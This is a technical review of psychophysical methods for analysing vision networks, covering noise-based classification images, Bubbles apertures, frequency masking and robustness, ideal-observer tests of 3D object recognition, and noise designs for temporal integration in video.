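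Replacing white noise with noise that has some of the structure of the training images can reduce the number of stimuli the method needs. Borji and Lin built such patterns from random combinations of small striped patches, which raised the accuracy of the MNIST maps to 35.5%. When they generated the patterns with a briefly trained image generator, about 100 stimuli were enough for a recognisable map. Structured noise also introduces the correlation problem from the four-pixel case. If the noise contains faint digits, its average may look like a digit for reasons that have little to do with the network. Borji and Lin give a correction, which divides the average by the noise's covariance, and a map from structured noise is hard to interpret without one.

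In their most convincing result, they planted a feature by stamping a small cross in the top-left corner of half of the training zeros and relabelling those images as ones. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly, so the cross could not be detected from ordinary accuracy, but it classified every stamped zero as a one. Its classification images showed a strong spot where the cross had been. Averaging over trials works well for a feature that always appears in the same place, and the method also located a stamp in CIFAR-10 photographs, even though it had failed to produce recognisable objects for that dataset.

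### Comparing networks with people in the same noise

Noise maps also allow a stricter comparison between networks and people than accuracy does. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, Neri used the noise and people's answers to directly estimate first- and second-order descriptions of how people detect and discriminate bars. He then tested whether a linear template followed by a decision could account for these descriptions. He found that tuning sharpened as the contrast approached threshold, whereas theories of vision predict that it should broaden at low contrast to average out noise.

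Neri (2022), in *Deep networks may capture biological behavior for shallow, but not deep*, tested convolutional networks on the same tasks and applied the same analysis. On summary measures such as the percentage of correct detections, some combinations of architecture and training showed human-like trends, but the more detailed descriptions revealed large discrepancies. A network can therefore resemble humans on summary measures and still process the bars quite differently.

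To test whether these networks can compute what people compute, Neri built a circuit that stood in for a human observer, fed it unstructured input and trained networks to copy its responses. The networks learned the richer descriptions, so they had the capacity, but standard training had not led them to use it. Like any retraining control, this experiment does not show which features the original networks used.

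Neri used simple bars as stimuli and tested architectures that were popular at the time, so the result doesn't show how a current network would compare on whole objects. More generally, many different internal filters can produce the same psychometric curve, and noise analysis can rule out some of them using the same trials.

### Random apertures

White noise seldom resembles a face, so it is an inefficient probe for a network that recognises faces. The Bubbles technique uses real images instead. On each trial, the experimenter covers most of an image, leaving only soft-edged round apertures in random places, and records whether the network still gives the right answer. The parts of the image that matter are those whose visibility correlates with correct answers over many trials.

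Xu, Garrod and colleagues, in *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, studied a ten-layer ResNet trained to name 2,000 computer-generated faces. The network was 99% accurate on new images that varied in pose, lighting, age and expression, and 100% accurate on frontal views. Before placing the apertures, they split each frontal image into five bands of detail, from fine (band 1) to coarse (band 5), so that a trial could reveal the eyebrows in fine detail and the chin only as a blur. They used between 200 and 2,000 apertures, in steps of 200, and ran 12,000 trials at each of the ten densities.

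For each pixel in each band, they calculated the mutual information between its visibility $V$ and the result $R$, correct or incorrect:

$$I(V;R) = \sum_{v,r} p(v,r)\,\log_2\frac{p(v,r)}{p(v)\,p(r)}$$

The value is zero when visibility makes no difference. If a pixel is visible on half of the trials, and accuracy is 60% when it is visible and 50% when it is hidden, the value is about 0.007 bits. Swapping the two accuracies would give the same value, so the experimenter must also compare the accuracies to learn whether the pixel helps or hurts. With so many pixels, some will reach a high value by chance. Xu and colleagues therefore used a permutation test, which compares the values with those obtained after shuffling the results among trials.

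The significant pixels were in bands 2 to 5. They covered details of the eyebrows and nose in band 2, the centre of the face in band 3, and most of the face in the two coarsest bands. Class activation mapping, an attribution method that combines the activations of the last convolutional layer, highlighted similar regions, but only on a 7 × 7 grid and without separating fine from coarse detail.

Filtering the same faces gave a consistent result. Accuracy was 97% without band 1 and fell to 16% when band 2 was also removed. When only one band was removed, accuracy fell more for coarser bands, and no single band was sufficient. People identify faces mainly from a narrower, middle range of detail, a difference that the network's accuracy did not show. However, some of the loss in accuracy may have occurred because filtered faces were unfamiliar to the network. Bubbles images are unfamiliar too,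 but they all have apertures, and the method compares trials that differ in where the apertures fell.

A map made at one density can't distinguish a network that needs both eyes from one that can use either. Suppose each eye is visible with probability $p$. If the network needs both, seeing the left eye raises its accuracy from zero to $p$. If either will do, seeing the left eye raises it from $p$ to 1, a gain of $1-p$. With dense apertures ($p = 0.8$), the gain is 80 points if the network needs both eyes and 20 if either will do. With sparse ones ($p = 0.2$), the gains are 20 and 80 points. So if a region's importance grows as the apertures become sparser, the network has a substitute for that region. Running the experiment at several densities therefore provides some of the information that the factorial design would, without the experimenter having to name the two cues first.

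### Noise in one frequency band at a time

Critical-band masking measures which scale of detail matters, but not where in the image it matters. An image's spatial frequencies describe how quickly its brightness varies. In an image 224 pixels wide, light and dark stripes that repeat every eight pixels have a frequency of 28 cycles per image. Stripes that repeat every four pixels have twice that frequency, 56 cycles per image, which is one octave higher. The experimenter adds noise restricted to one octave, raises it until accuracy falls to a chosen level, and repeats this for the other octaves. The observer is most sensitive to the band with the lowest noise threshold.

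For a linear observer the thresholds reveal the weights. Suppose the signal changes the observer's total by $S$, the total already varies by an amount $V$ for other reasons, and band $b$ has weight $w_b$. Noise of power $N$ in that band adds $w_b^2 N$ to the variance:

$$d' = \frac{S}{\sqrt{V + w_b^2 N}}$$

Setting d′ to its criterion value $d'_c$ and solving for the noise gives

$$N_b = \frac{S^2/d'^2_c - V}{w_b^2}$$

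The numerator is the same for every band, so the threshold standard deviation is inversely proportional to the weight. For an observer with weights of 1, 2 and 1 in three bands, the threshold standard deviation is twice as high in the outer bands as in the middle one.

A band's weight can differ from how much information the network gets from it. A band with no signal can still have a large weight, so adding noise to it harms performance but deleting it does not. Masking and deletion are therefore worth running together. People may also learn to attend to the bands without noise, which would make every band look less important, but a frozen network cannot learn to do this.

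Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied the method to object recognition. They cite Fletcher's 1940 work on hearing and Solomon and Pelli's 1994 study of letters as precedents. They used 50% accuracy as the threshold criterion and fitted a bell-shaped curve to the thresholds to summarise each observer's channel, the range of frequencies it uses. People differed little from one another, relying on a channel about one octave wide, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and noise outside it had little effect on them. The networks' channels were broader and varied more.

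### Does the choice of frequencies explain robustness?

The 2023 study also connected these channels to adversarial robustness, a network's ability to withstand image changes that are designed to cause errors and are often too small for people to notice. Across networks trained on images altered in this way, channel properties correlated strongly with robustness. They also correlated with shape bias, the preference for shape over texture in conflict images. However, adversarial training widened the networks' channels even further beyond the width of the human channel, which is evidence against the idea that networks would be more robust if they used the same frequencies as people.

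Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the causal claim. They used copies of ResNet-18 trained to make one layer's activations resemble recordings from an area of the human visual cortex. Networks guided by later visual areas were more robust. To estimate which frequencies a network relied on, the researchers calculated the small changes that fooled it and measured how much of their power fell in each band. Across the guided networks and controls, the share in the human channel had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness, compared with 0.87 for the share below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 for the share in the finest octave.

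They then tried to make networks robust by changing the frequencies alone. They trained new networks on 50 ImageNet categories and altered 30% or 50% of the training images by phase scrambling, which destroys the structure in chosen bands but keeps their power. Leaving only the human channel intact encourages a network to rely on it during training. They trained five separate copies of each version.

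| Structure left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel only | Lower, and lower still with more altered images |
| Low frequencies (three versions) | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, lowest frequencies in others | Lower |
| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except the lowest frequencies | Lower by a larger amount |

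The networks' measured reliance did move towards the bands left intact, so a weak manipulation does not explain the failure. In the low-frequency versions it moved much further than in the brain-guided networks, but brought much less robustness. Scrambled training images cannot be harmful in themselves, or the low-frequency versions would have suffered too. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations, and suggest that robustness comes from how those representations are arranged. Their experiments provide stronger evidence against the frequency shift as the cause of robustness than for the arrangement of the representations.

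The correlation of 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks because both measures come from attacks on the same networks. One is how often small changes to the image succeed, and the other is how the power of those changes is distributed across frequencies. These attacks show which frequencies disturb the network most easily, which are not necessarily the ones it normally uses to recognise objects.

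This difference in measurement also limits what the 2026 study implies about the 2023 one. Shao and colleagues changed which frequencies a network relied on, but did not use noise to measure the width of its channel. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that steering a network towards the human band makes it robust, at least for a ResNet-18 steered through its training images. A narrower channel might still help, although adversarial training evidently makes networks more robust without narrowing the channel. Running critical-band masking on the networks from the 2026 study would show whether steering had narrowed their channels or only moved them.

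## Worked case: flat views or three-dimensional structure

An experimenter can test whether an observer treats an image as a flat pattern or as one view of a solid object by adding noise to the object instead of to its picture. The experimenter moves the object's corners at random, then draws the result from a chosen angle. Psychologists debated this question about human vision in the 1990s. The debate produced an unusually clean experiment and later a mathematical reply to it, and both also apply to networks.

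### Views, combinations of views, and solid models

Suppose an observer learns an object from a few pictures and must later recognise it from a new angle. The observer might compare the new image with each stored picture separately, perhaps rotating or stretching the picture to improve the fit. It might combine several stored pictures to work out how the object should look from the new angle. Or it might build a model of the object's three-dimensional (3D) structure and check whether any view of the model fits the image.

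A little geometry shows where these accounts differ. Under parallel projection, which ignores perspective, a corner at $(x, y, z)$ appears in the picture at $(x, y)$, and its depth $z$ has no effect. If the object then turns by an angle $\theta$ about a vertical axis, the corner appears at

$$x' = x\cos\theta + z\sin\theta, \qquad y' = y$$

Suppose two corners are at the same height and both have $x = 1$, but one is at depth 0 and the other at depth 1. Seen head-on, they coincide. After a turn of 30°, they appear at 0.87 and 1.37, so the difference in depth now puts them 0.5 apart in the image.

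An observer that stored only the head-on picture cannot predict this gap. It can apply an affine change to the picture (any mixture of rotating, stretching, shearing and shifting), but the two corners are a single point in that picture, so they always move together. For a flat object, though, an affine change reproduces the turn exactly, because all the corners lie in one plane and each corner's depth is a fixed combination of its $x$ and $y$.

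With two stored pictures, the problem disappears. If a corner appears at $x_0$ head-on and at $x_{30}$ after a 30° turn, then after a 60° turn it appears at

$$x_{60} = \sqrt{3}\,x_{30} - x_0$$

This gives the correct values, 0.5 and 1.37, for the two corners. The same two coefficients work for every corner of every rigid object, and depth does not appear in the equation. Ullman and Basri built a recognition method on combinations of this kind in 1991. An observer that uses such a combination never calculates depth, but it relies on a regularity that exists only because objects are solid. It is therefore hard to say whether its representation is flat or three-dimensional.

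### Why new viewpoints are harder for any observer

Researchers usually taught people an object from some angles and tested them from others. They took worse performance from the new angles as evidence for stored views, and equal performance as evidence for a 3D representation. The results conflicted. People recognised line drawings built from simple solid parts about equally well from new angles, but did worse with bent wires, smooth blobs and faces.

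Liu and Kersten argue in *2D Observers for Human 3D Object Recognition?* that neither inference is valid. The information in an image changes with the viewpoint, so accuracy can change too, regardless of what the observer has stored.

Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object-recognition task*, measured how much of the difficulty comes from the task. They simulated an ideal observer that identified which of three objects was present in pixel noise, using a stored copy of every view that might appear. As they allowed more views per object, the signal strength required for 79% correct rose and then levelled off. They used the number of views at which it levelled off to measure the task's complexity.

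| Objects in the task | Views per object |
|---|---|
| Simple geometric solids | 700 |
| Mechanical parts of a model car | 920 |
| Upright faces | 3,400 |
| Bent wires | More than 25,000 |

The figures are rough. A second estimate for the geometric solids, using different random views, came to 1,200, and the number also rises with the required accuracy. But the gap between solids and wires is far larger than this uncertainty. When a task needs many views, each view covers only a narrow range of angles, so people who learn the object from a few views will tend to do badly at other angles. Some of the human disagreement may therefore come from the choice of objects.

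The complexity also depends on what the observer must tell the object apart from. Telling a wire object from other wires took more than 25,000 views, but telling one from a wedge and a cylinder took only about 12. A network that recognises a chair from every angle when the alternatives are dogs and aeroplanes may therefore succeed only because the task is easy.

### The wire-object experiment

To account for the task's difficulty, Liu and Kersten compared people with constrained ideal observers. They used 12 objects in four classes of increasing regularity, named Balls, Irregular, Symmetric and V-Shaped. The V-Shaped objects were planar. Three people learned each object from 11 views, spaced 60° apart around a horizontal and a vertical axis.

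On each trial, the computer made two distorted copies of the learned object by adding Gaussian noise to the 3D position of every corner. One copy, the target, always had noise with a standard deviation of 0.254 cm. The other, the distractor, had more. Both appeared from the same angle, either one of the 11 learned views or a new one. The person chose the copy that looked more like the original. A staircase procedure adjusted the distractor's noise to find the threshold, the level at which the person was right 75% of the time. A lower threshold means better performance, because the person can tell apart copies with closer noise levels.

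The noise was equally strong in all three directions, so the noise visible in the picture was equally strong from every viewpoint. A new viewpoint therefore changed only how well the observer knew where the undistorted corners should be.

The people did the same task as four simulated observers, which received the corner positions in the picture and stored the same 11 views.

| Simulated observer | What it can do to a stored view | How it reaches a decision |
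|---|---|---|
| 2D ideal | Rotate it in the picture plane or reflect it | Adds up the probabilities over all views and rotations |
| 2D affine ideal | Make any affine change | Adds up the probabilities over all views and affine changes |
| Affine nearest neighbour | Make any affine change | Finds the best fit for each view and adds up the results |
| Radial basis functions | Rotate it in the picture plane | Takes a weighted sum of similarities, with weights fitted to the learned views |

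For an image $S$ of an object $O$ with stored views $T_i$, the 2D ideal observer computes

$$p(S \mid O) \propto \sum_i \int_0^{2\pi} \exp\!\left(-\frac{|S - T_i(\phi)|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) d\phi$$

where $T_i(\phi)$ is view $i$ rotated by $\phi$. It does this for both copies and chooses the more probable one. The sum is where the constraint enters. Each stored view contributes its own term, so the observer never uses one view to work out what another implies.

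The affine ideal observer replaces the single angle with the six numbers that define an affine change. Liu and Kersten derive its formula in *2D Affine Transformations Cannot Account for Human 3D Object Recognition*. They assume that each number has a Gaussian distribution centered on the value that leaves the picture unchanged. The squared distance between the image and the altered view is quadratic in the six numbers, so the expression under the integral is also Gaussian, and completing the square gives an exact answer without a search through possible stretches and shears.

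### Why beating the best observer refutes the rest

A model can match people's performance without working as they do. The radial-basis model's accuracy falls as the viewpoint changes, much as people's does. Some researchers had concluded from this that people also interpolate between stored views. Liu and Kersten reply that a model with some 3D information could produce the same curve with suitable tuning.

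A constrained ideal observer allows a firmer conclusion, because no other observer under the same restriction can do better. If a person does better with the same information, every version of the restricted account is wrong, including those that nobody has simulated. But if a person does worse, that doesn't show the restricted account is right, because the person could have a good 3D model and use it badly.

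An earlier experiment with a very similar task shows how far apart the limits can be. Liu, Knill and Kersten (1995), in *Object classification for human and ideal observers*, found that people used at most 20% of the information in the stimuli. Yet their efficiency exceeded 100% relative to the 2D ideal observer, which means they did better than the best observer that only rotates stored pictures.

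Beating the model is not conclusive, though, because people saw shading and which parts of the object hid others, while the simulated observers received only corner positions. Liu and Kersten therefore tested whether people's efficiency relative to each model was higher on new views than on learned ones. Efficiency here is the extra noise variance the model needs in the distractor divided by the extra variance the person needs. They counted about as many hidden parts in the new views as in the learned ones and judged that shading was similar too, so these extra cues should help equally in both conditions. They also mixed the two kinds of view at random so that people would use one strategy throughout.

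Efficiency was higher on new views than on learned views for every class except the planar V-shaped objects, and several new-view efficiencies exceeded 100%. Liu and Kersten compared efficiency relative to the affine ideal on new and learned views of the Irregular and Symmetric objects, and found a significant difference. They used six objects and three people, which gives 18 pairs, and a significant difference requires at least 13 of them to go the same way. Efficiency also rose from the Balls to the Irregular to the Symmetric objects, which suggests that people used 3D regularities such as symmetry.

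Liu and Kersten made this result harder to obtain by tuning the affine ideal and the radial-basis model to do as well as possible on the new views, which minimized people's relative efficiency there. The models' input also identified each corner, except for a possible reversal of the order, while people had to work out which corner was which from the picture.

Comparing new with learned views has its own weakness, because internal noise could produce the same difference in efficiency. Suppose the extra variance an observer needs is proportional to the total variation it faces. For the affine ideal, that variation might be 1 unit on learned views and 4 units on new ones, where the stored pictures fit less well. A person who matches pictures in the same way but has internal noise worth 1 unit would face 2 and 5 units. Even without any 3D knowledge, that person's efficiency would be 50% (1/2)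 on learned views and 80% (4/5) on new ones.

Internal noise cannot explain efficiencies above 100%, and extra cues that help equally from every angle cannot easily explain the advantage on new views. Someone defending the separate-views account would have to invoke both noise and extra cues. The evidence is therefore strong against observers that only rotate stored pictures. It is good but less decisive against observers that also stretch and shear them, because the case against them relies more on the comparison between new and learned views and on three people with 120 trials for each kind of view.

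### Breuel's reply

People could beat both ideal observers and still recognise objects by comparing them with stored views. Breuel (2003) proves this in *View Based Methods can achieve Bayes-Optimal 3D Recognition*.

He considers an observer that can only measure how similar the new image $V$ is to each stored view, and must base its decision $D$ on those numbers:

$$D(V) = f\big(S(V,T_1),\, S(V,T_2),\, \dots,\, S(V,T_N)\big)$$

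Here $S$ is ordinary distance, with no rotation or stretching, but $f$ can be any function. The observer also knows how similar the stored views are to one another.

An image of $k$ corners is a list of $2k$ numbers, or a point in $2k$-dimensional space. Distances to enough known points fix the position of an unknown one. In a plane, two distances leave two possible positions, mirror images of each other, and a third distance determines which is correct. Breuel shows that in $2k$ dimensions, almost any collection of at least $2k$ stored views determines all the coordinates, up to a shift, rotation or reflection of the whole collection. For an object with five corners, that means ten views, which can be of other objects.

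Once the observer has the coordinates, it has lost nothing that matters for recognition. It can apply the best possible 3D recognition rule to them and make exactly the same decisions as an observer that had the images all along. It also needs no more training views, because it can recover those views in the same way. No comparison of error rates can therefore separate the best view-based observer from the best 3D observer. (Breuel uses the reconstruction only to prove that the information is there. He expects that much simpler functions could come close to the same accuracy when the observer has stored very many views.)

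The result seems to contradict Liu and Kersten's because the two define the restriction differently. Liu and Kersten's ideal observers add up a separate probability for each stored view, which is only one possible choice of $f$. Breuel argues that these observers are the best at certain 2D matching problems, but that better ones can be built from 2D similarities.

His definition is broad enough to let $f$ build a 3D model. In an appendix, he constructs a "similarity" that interleaves the digits of all the coordinates, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324, and a single number contains both pictures in full. The proof therefore shows that comparing an image with stored views does not by itself limit an observer. It does not show that 3D structure is irrelevant to human vision. To limit the observer, one would have to restrict how the comparisons may be combined, how many views are stored, or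 how precise the similarities are, which the proof leaves unrestricted by assuming exact distances.

Liu and Kersten's finding still supports a narrower conclusion. If people outperform the two ideal observers with the same information, they must use what several views jointly imply about the object, or some general knowledge of how views change, rather than matching each stored view separately. The finding leaves open whether they represent this as a list of depths or as a rule for combining pictures.

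A 3D representation does not guarantee the best performance either. When the training views are noisy, many solid shapes are consistent with them. An observer that keeps only the most likely shape ignores that uncertainty, and Breuel points out that it will generally make more errors than one that considers every plausible shape. A flexible view-based observer could also outperform an observer that keeps only one shape.

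### Transfer to new objects and the history of learning

Error rates on familiar objects do not resolve this ambiguity, so the next question is whether an observer can recognise a new object after seeing it once. One picture of an arbitrary object does not determine its depths, so a 3D observer has to fill them in from assumptions. An observer that combines views of the same object has only one view, and so nothing to combine.

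In *Learning View Generalization Functions* (2003), Breuel studied this case with simulated paperclips, each made of five straight segments in random directions. He trained a classifier on pairs of views from 200 paperclips to judge whether two views came from the same one. He then tested it on new paperclips by giving it one view and having it pick which of two others showed the same paperclip, so guessing would give 50% errors. The table compares its errors with those from using ordinary distance between the pictures.

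| Description of each view | Errors using picture distance (%) | Errors after learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Angles at the corners | 19.9 | 10.9 |
| Positions of the corners, in order | 8.4 | 0.38 |
| Corners marked on a 40 × 40 grid | 32 | 7.9 |

The classifier had learned how turning an object in depth is likely to change its picture, and this knowledge carried over to new shapes. It could not have recovered the exact shape of a new paperclip from one view. The approach also worked on photographs, with a small network as the classifier. After training on 70 household-scale objects from a standard image collection, the network misidentified views of 30 new objects 20.3% of the time, compared with 40.0% for picture distance.

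Transfer to new objects is therefore good evidence that the observer does more than interpolate between stored views of each object. It does not prove that the observer builds 3D models, because a learned comparison of flat pictures can also transfer.

Breuel suggests looking at what the observer knew before learning. A system with the geometry of solid objects built in should cope with new viewpoints from the start, while a general-purpose learner would need time to learn how views change. The built-in system might also fail to adapt to objects that, unlike solid objects, change shape as the viewpoint moves. He considers such experiments difficult in people, because a person's training includes everything they have ever seen.

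With a network, the experimenter controls all of the training. One could train separate copies on 10, 100 and 1,000 objects and plot their accuracy on new objects against the number of training objects. If accuracy is high even after ten, the design itself probably favours solid geometry. One could also invent a world in which a corner moves by $z^2\sin\theta$ instead of $z\sin\theta$. A network that learns this world as quickly as the real one has no built-in preference for rigid rotation. (It might still learn a perfectly good 3D representation when it trains on real objects.)

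### A protocol for a network

Liu and Kersten's experiment needs only small changes to work on a network:

1. Choose solid wire objects that are hard to tell apart, along with some flat ones for which affine matching should be enough.
2. Draw them as dots or thin lines without shading, so that the network and the ideal observers have the same information.
3. Train several copies of the network on a fixed set of views of each object, and give the ideal observers every one of those views.
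4. On each test trial, distort the object's corners twice, draw both copies from the same angle, and take the copy with the higher score for that object as the network's choice.
5. Find the distractor noise that gives 75% correct, separately for learned and new views.
6. Run the two constrained ideal observers on the same images, together with one that knows the true 3D shape.

Removing the shading fixes the main weakness of the human version. If the network's efficiency relative to the affine ideal then exceeds 100% on new views, it cannot be matching each view separately, and this conclusion doesn't require comparing new views with learned ones. If its efficiency is below 100%, the network may still be using 3D structure, but inefficiently, or the distortions may be too unlike its training images. Distorting some of the training objects too would reduce this mismatch, but could change what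 the network learns.

The next step is to test transfer. The table gives the predictions of each account for objects that are not flat.

| Account | Learned view, rotated in the picture | Known object, new angle in depth | New object, seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate views, rotated if necessary | Succeeds | Succeeds only near a stored view | Succeeds only near the stored view |
| Combination of the object's own views | Succeeds | Succeeds with enough views | No advantage over separate views |
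| Learned rule for how views change | Succeeds | Succeeds | Partly succeeds |
| 3D model | Succeeds | Succeeds with enough views | Succeeds as far as assumptions supply the depths |

The last two rows are nearly the same in every column, as Breuel's proof suggests they should be. An experimenter whose results match these rows can rule out separate views and simple interpolation, but needs evidence from the network's training history or internal activations to choose between a 3D model and a learned rule.

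### How trained networks generalise to new orientations

The published test closest to the transfer table is *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021). They trained networks to name 50 individual objects, such as 50 different aeroplanes. Between 10 and 40 of these appeared in training from every orientation, and the rest appeared only in a restricted range, for example with the nose pointing down. They then tested the restricted objects in all the other orientations. The fully seen objects gave the networks plenty of opportunity to learn how an object's appearance changes with orientation, and the test measured whether they applied this to the restricted objects.

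It did so mainly for orientations that look like flat rotations of the ones it had seen. Cooper and colleagues measured this by finding the axis $\mathbf{e}$ of the rotation that takes a trained orientation to the tested one, and comparing it with the camera's line of sight $\mathbf{c}$:

$$E = \max\,|\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{e}|$$

The maximum is over all the trained orientations. $E$ is 1 when the object only has to rotate within the picture from at least one trained orientation, and 0 when the rotation from every trained orientation is a pure turn in depth. They added a measure of how small the rotation was and another to account for orientations with similar outlines, such as a plane seen from the front and from behind. A formula combining these measures correlated above 0.8 with the network's accuracy across orientations in every condition they tested.

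As more objects appeared from every orientation, accuracy on the restricted objects improved, mostly for flat rotations. In the remaining orientations it stayed at or below chance. The pattern held for ResNet-18, two other networks with convolutional layers and a vision transformer. It also held when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the restricted ones were angular block figures. Pretraining ResNet-18 on ImageNet made no meaningful difference.

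These results fit the first row of the table well. The networks tolerated rotation within the picture and small turns in depth, as an observer with separate, rotatable views would. They did not apply what they could have learned about depth from the other objects to the restricted ones. Breuel's classifier learned a transferable rule from 200 paperclips, so such rules can be learned. But he trained it to compare pairs of views, which directly rewards such a rule, whereas training to name objects does not.

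Response bias could also explain accuracy at or below guessing. Outside the restricted range, every training image showed one of the fully seen objects. A network could therefore learn that an aeroplane in an unusual orientation is always one of those, and never give a restricted object's name even if it could recognise the object. Comparing only the network's scores for the restricted objects would remove this bias. The condition with two kinds of object provides some evidence against this explanation. There, a block figure in any orientation could only be one of the restricted objects, but accuracy in the difficult orientations was still no better than guessing among them.

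Cooper and colleagues suspect that rotations in depth are hard for networks because parts of an object hide one another. Wire objects would test this, since their parts hide very little of one another. If networks fail just as badly on wire objects, hidden parts are not the main cause.

### Sensitivity to depth in line drawings

Another kind of test needs no training on new objects. Biscione and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob and colleagues (2021) on VGG-16, based on an older one with people. The experimenter takes two simple figures, each made of three line segments, and adds the same extra lines to both, so the difference between them stays the same. In the older experiment, people told the figures apart much faster with one set of extra lines but not with another. The helpful lines probably made the drawings look solid, so that a small difference in the picture became a difference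 in 3D shape.

The experimenter can look for the same effect in a network by comparing its activations for the two figures. If the network encodes the figures' apparent solidity, the helpful lines should make the activations less alike. Jacob and colleagues found no evidence of the human pattern in VGG-16, which suggests that it did not encode the drawings' 3D structure. Matching the added lines rules out the simplest two-dimensional explanation for an advantage. But the negative result concerns one old network and a kind of drawing unlike the photographs it trained on, and similarity between activations does not show what the network's answers depend on.

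Some sensitivity to solid shape can also come from flat cues. When an object turns, some features of its picture stay largely the same, while others, such as how sharply an edge curves, change with the angle. People notice a difference between two images more readily when it is in one of the stable features. Biscione and colleagues tested 15 newer networks and found that they too represented images as more different when a stable feature changed. A network that relies on such features could recognise many objects from new angles without estimating any depths. Biscione and colleagues' finding is tentative because they took each network's result from the layer with the largest effect, and results often varied considerably between layers.

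People are more likely to confuse two figures when a part has moved but kept its relation to the other parts than when that relation has changed. The same networks did not treat the changed relation as the larger difference. This is evidence against a 3D representation that lists an object's solid parts and how they fit together. However, the figures were flat line drawings, and the test provides little evidence about other kinds of 3D representation.

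Cooper and colleagues mention several attempts to supply what ordinary networks seem to lack: systems that contain 3D models of objects, networks designed to respond consistently to rotations, and the Light Field Networks in O'Connell and colleagues' *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences with Deep Neural Networks* (2025). If such a network recognises new objects across large rotations in depth, comparing it with an ordinary network trained on the same views would show whether its design is responsible. Researchers would still need to test whether the network's answers depend on estimated depths, for example by altering the activations that seem to encode them.

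## Worked case: spatial form or change over time

A network given a whole video might recognise an action from a single informative frame, combine evidence from separate frames, or use changes between frames. All three strategies can benefit from longer clips, so they are easy to confuse, and "the network uses temporal information" could describe any of them.

### What each strategy predicts

Suppose a network gives every frame a score for "walking". A best-frame observer answers from the highest score in the clip, and an averaging observer answers from the sum of all the scores. Neither value depends on the order of the frames, so shuffling a clip doesn't change either observer's answer. If shuffling changes a network's answers, the network is not a pure version of either observer.

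An observer can use change over time in two ways. It can track local motion, which is how far and in which direction each small part of the picture moves, or it can recognise the posture in each frame and then check the order of the postures. The table gives predictions for a point-light display, except in the last column, which concerns video made of moving noise.

| Strategy | Frames shuffled | Frames reversed | Each dot displaced by a fixed random amount | Dots jump along the limbs between frames | No single frame shows the object |
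|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best frame | No change | No change | Fails | Mostly survives | Fails |
| Average over frames | No change | No change | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Local motion | Fails | Reports the reversed action | May survive | Fails | Survives |
| Order of postures | Fails | Reports the reversed action | Fails | Survives | Fails |

Two of these tests, shuffling and reversal, need careful interpretation. Shuffling creates sudden jumps that never occur in training videos, so a network may fail on shuffled clips even if it doesn't use frame order to recognize the action. Reversal keeps the movement smooth, but it can change the right answer. A reversed clip of someone sitting down looks like someone standing up, so an observer that follows the motion perfectly will answer "standing up", and the experimenter will mark it wrong. Counting how often the observer names the reversed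 action is therefore more informative than counting its errors.

None of these tests reliably separates the best-frame observer from the averaging one. That requires noise.

### Independent and frozen noise

Suppose each frame on its own supports a d′ of 0.5, which gives 64% correct in a two-alternative forced choice. If the noise varies independently from frame to frame, adding up the scores of $n$ frames multiplies the signal by $n$ but the standard deviation of the noise only by $\sqrt{n}$:

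$$d'_n = \frac{n \times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.5\sqrt{n}$$

With 16 frames, d′ is 2, which gives 92% correct. Now suppose the experimenter freezes the noise, so that the same random error affects the score of every frame. The sum is then just 16 times the score of one frame, and d′ stays at 0.5. If the errors in different frames have a correlation of $\rho$, the result lies in between:

$$d'_n = 0.5\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

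For a correlation of 0.5, 16 frames give a d′ of 0.69, and no number of frames can raise it above 0.71.

An observer that subtracts successive frames is affected quite differently. Suppose the horizontal position of a dot in frame $t$ is

$$x_t = a + vt + n_t$$

where $a$ depends on the posture, $v$ is the dot's speed and $n_t$ is position noise. If the noise is frozen, subtracting one frame from the next cancels it and leaves exactly $v$. The subtraction also cancels $a$, so this observer learns how the dot moves but not where it belongs on the body.

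If the position in each frame has independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two frames has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The average of the 15 differences from 16 frames depends only on the first and last positions, because the ones in between cancel. This speed estimate is 33% as efficient as fitting a straight line through all 16 positions.

The experimenter can therefore test each network with both kinds of noise. If performance improves with more frames under independent noise but not under frozen noise, the network is probably pooling evidence from separate frames. If frozen noise reduces performance only slightly on a task that can be solved using motion, the network is probably comparing frames.

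The noise must be frozen relative to the evidence, not just on the screen. If a figure walks across a fixed pattern of pixel noise, its limbs cover different pixels in each frame, so the errors in the frame scores are partly independent and averaging the scores still helps. Giving each dot a fixed displacement relative to the body avoids most of this problem.

### Why longer clips help without integration

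An observer can do better on longer clips without integrating, that is, without adding up evidence over time. It can wait for one frame with an extreme score, answer from that frame alone, and guess if no such frame appears. A longer clip is more likely to contain such a frame, so improvement with clip length does not by itself show that an observer integrates, though it is often taken as evidence of this.

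Suppose the observer must decide whether a figure faces left or right. Each frame's score averages $+m$ for one direction and $-m$ for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. An integrating observer answers according to the sign of the sum and is correct with probability $\Phi(m\sqrt{n})$. The extreme-sample observer answers at the first score beyond $+2$ or $-2$. If a frame crosses the correct cut-off with probability $p$ and the wrong one with probability $q$, its probability of being correct is

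$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2(p+q)}\left[1-(1-p-q)^n\right]$$

The table compares an integrator with $m = 0.2$ and an extreme-sample observer with $m = 0.5$.

| Frames | Integrator (% correct) | Extreme-sample observer (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 53 |
| 4 | 66 | 61 |
| 16 | 79 | 79 |
| 32 | 87 | 88 |
| 64 | 95 | 91 |

The integrator and the extreme-sample observer both improve steadily, and between 16 and 32 frames they are almost indistinguishable. The extreme-sample observer gets more evidence from each frame than the integrator but uses it less well. An experimenter who doesn't know how much evidence the observer gets from a frame can't tell which of the two they are testing.

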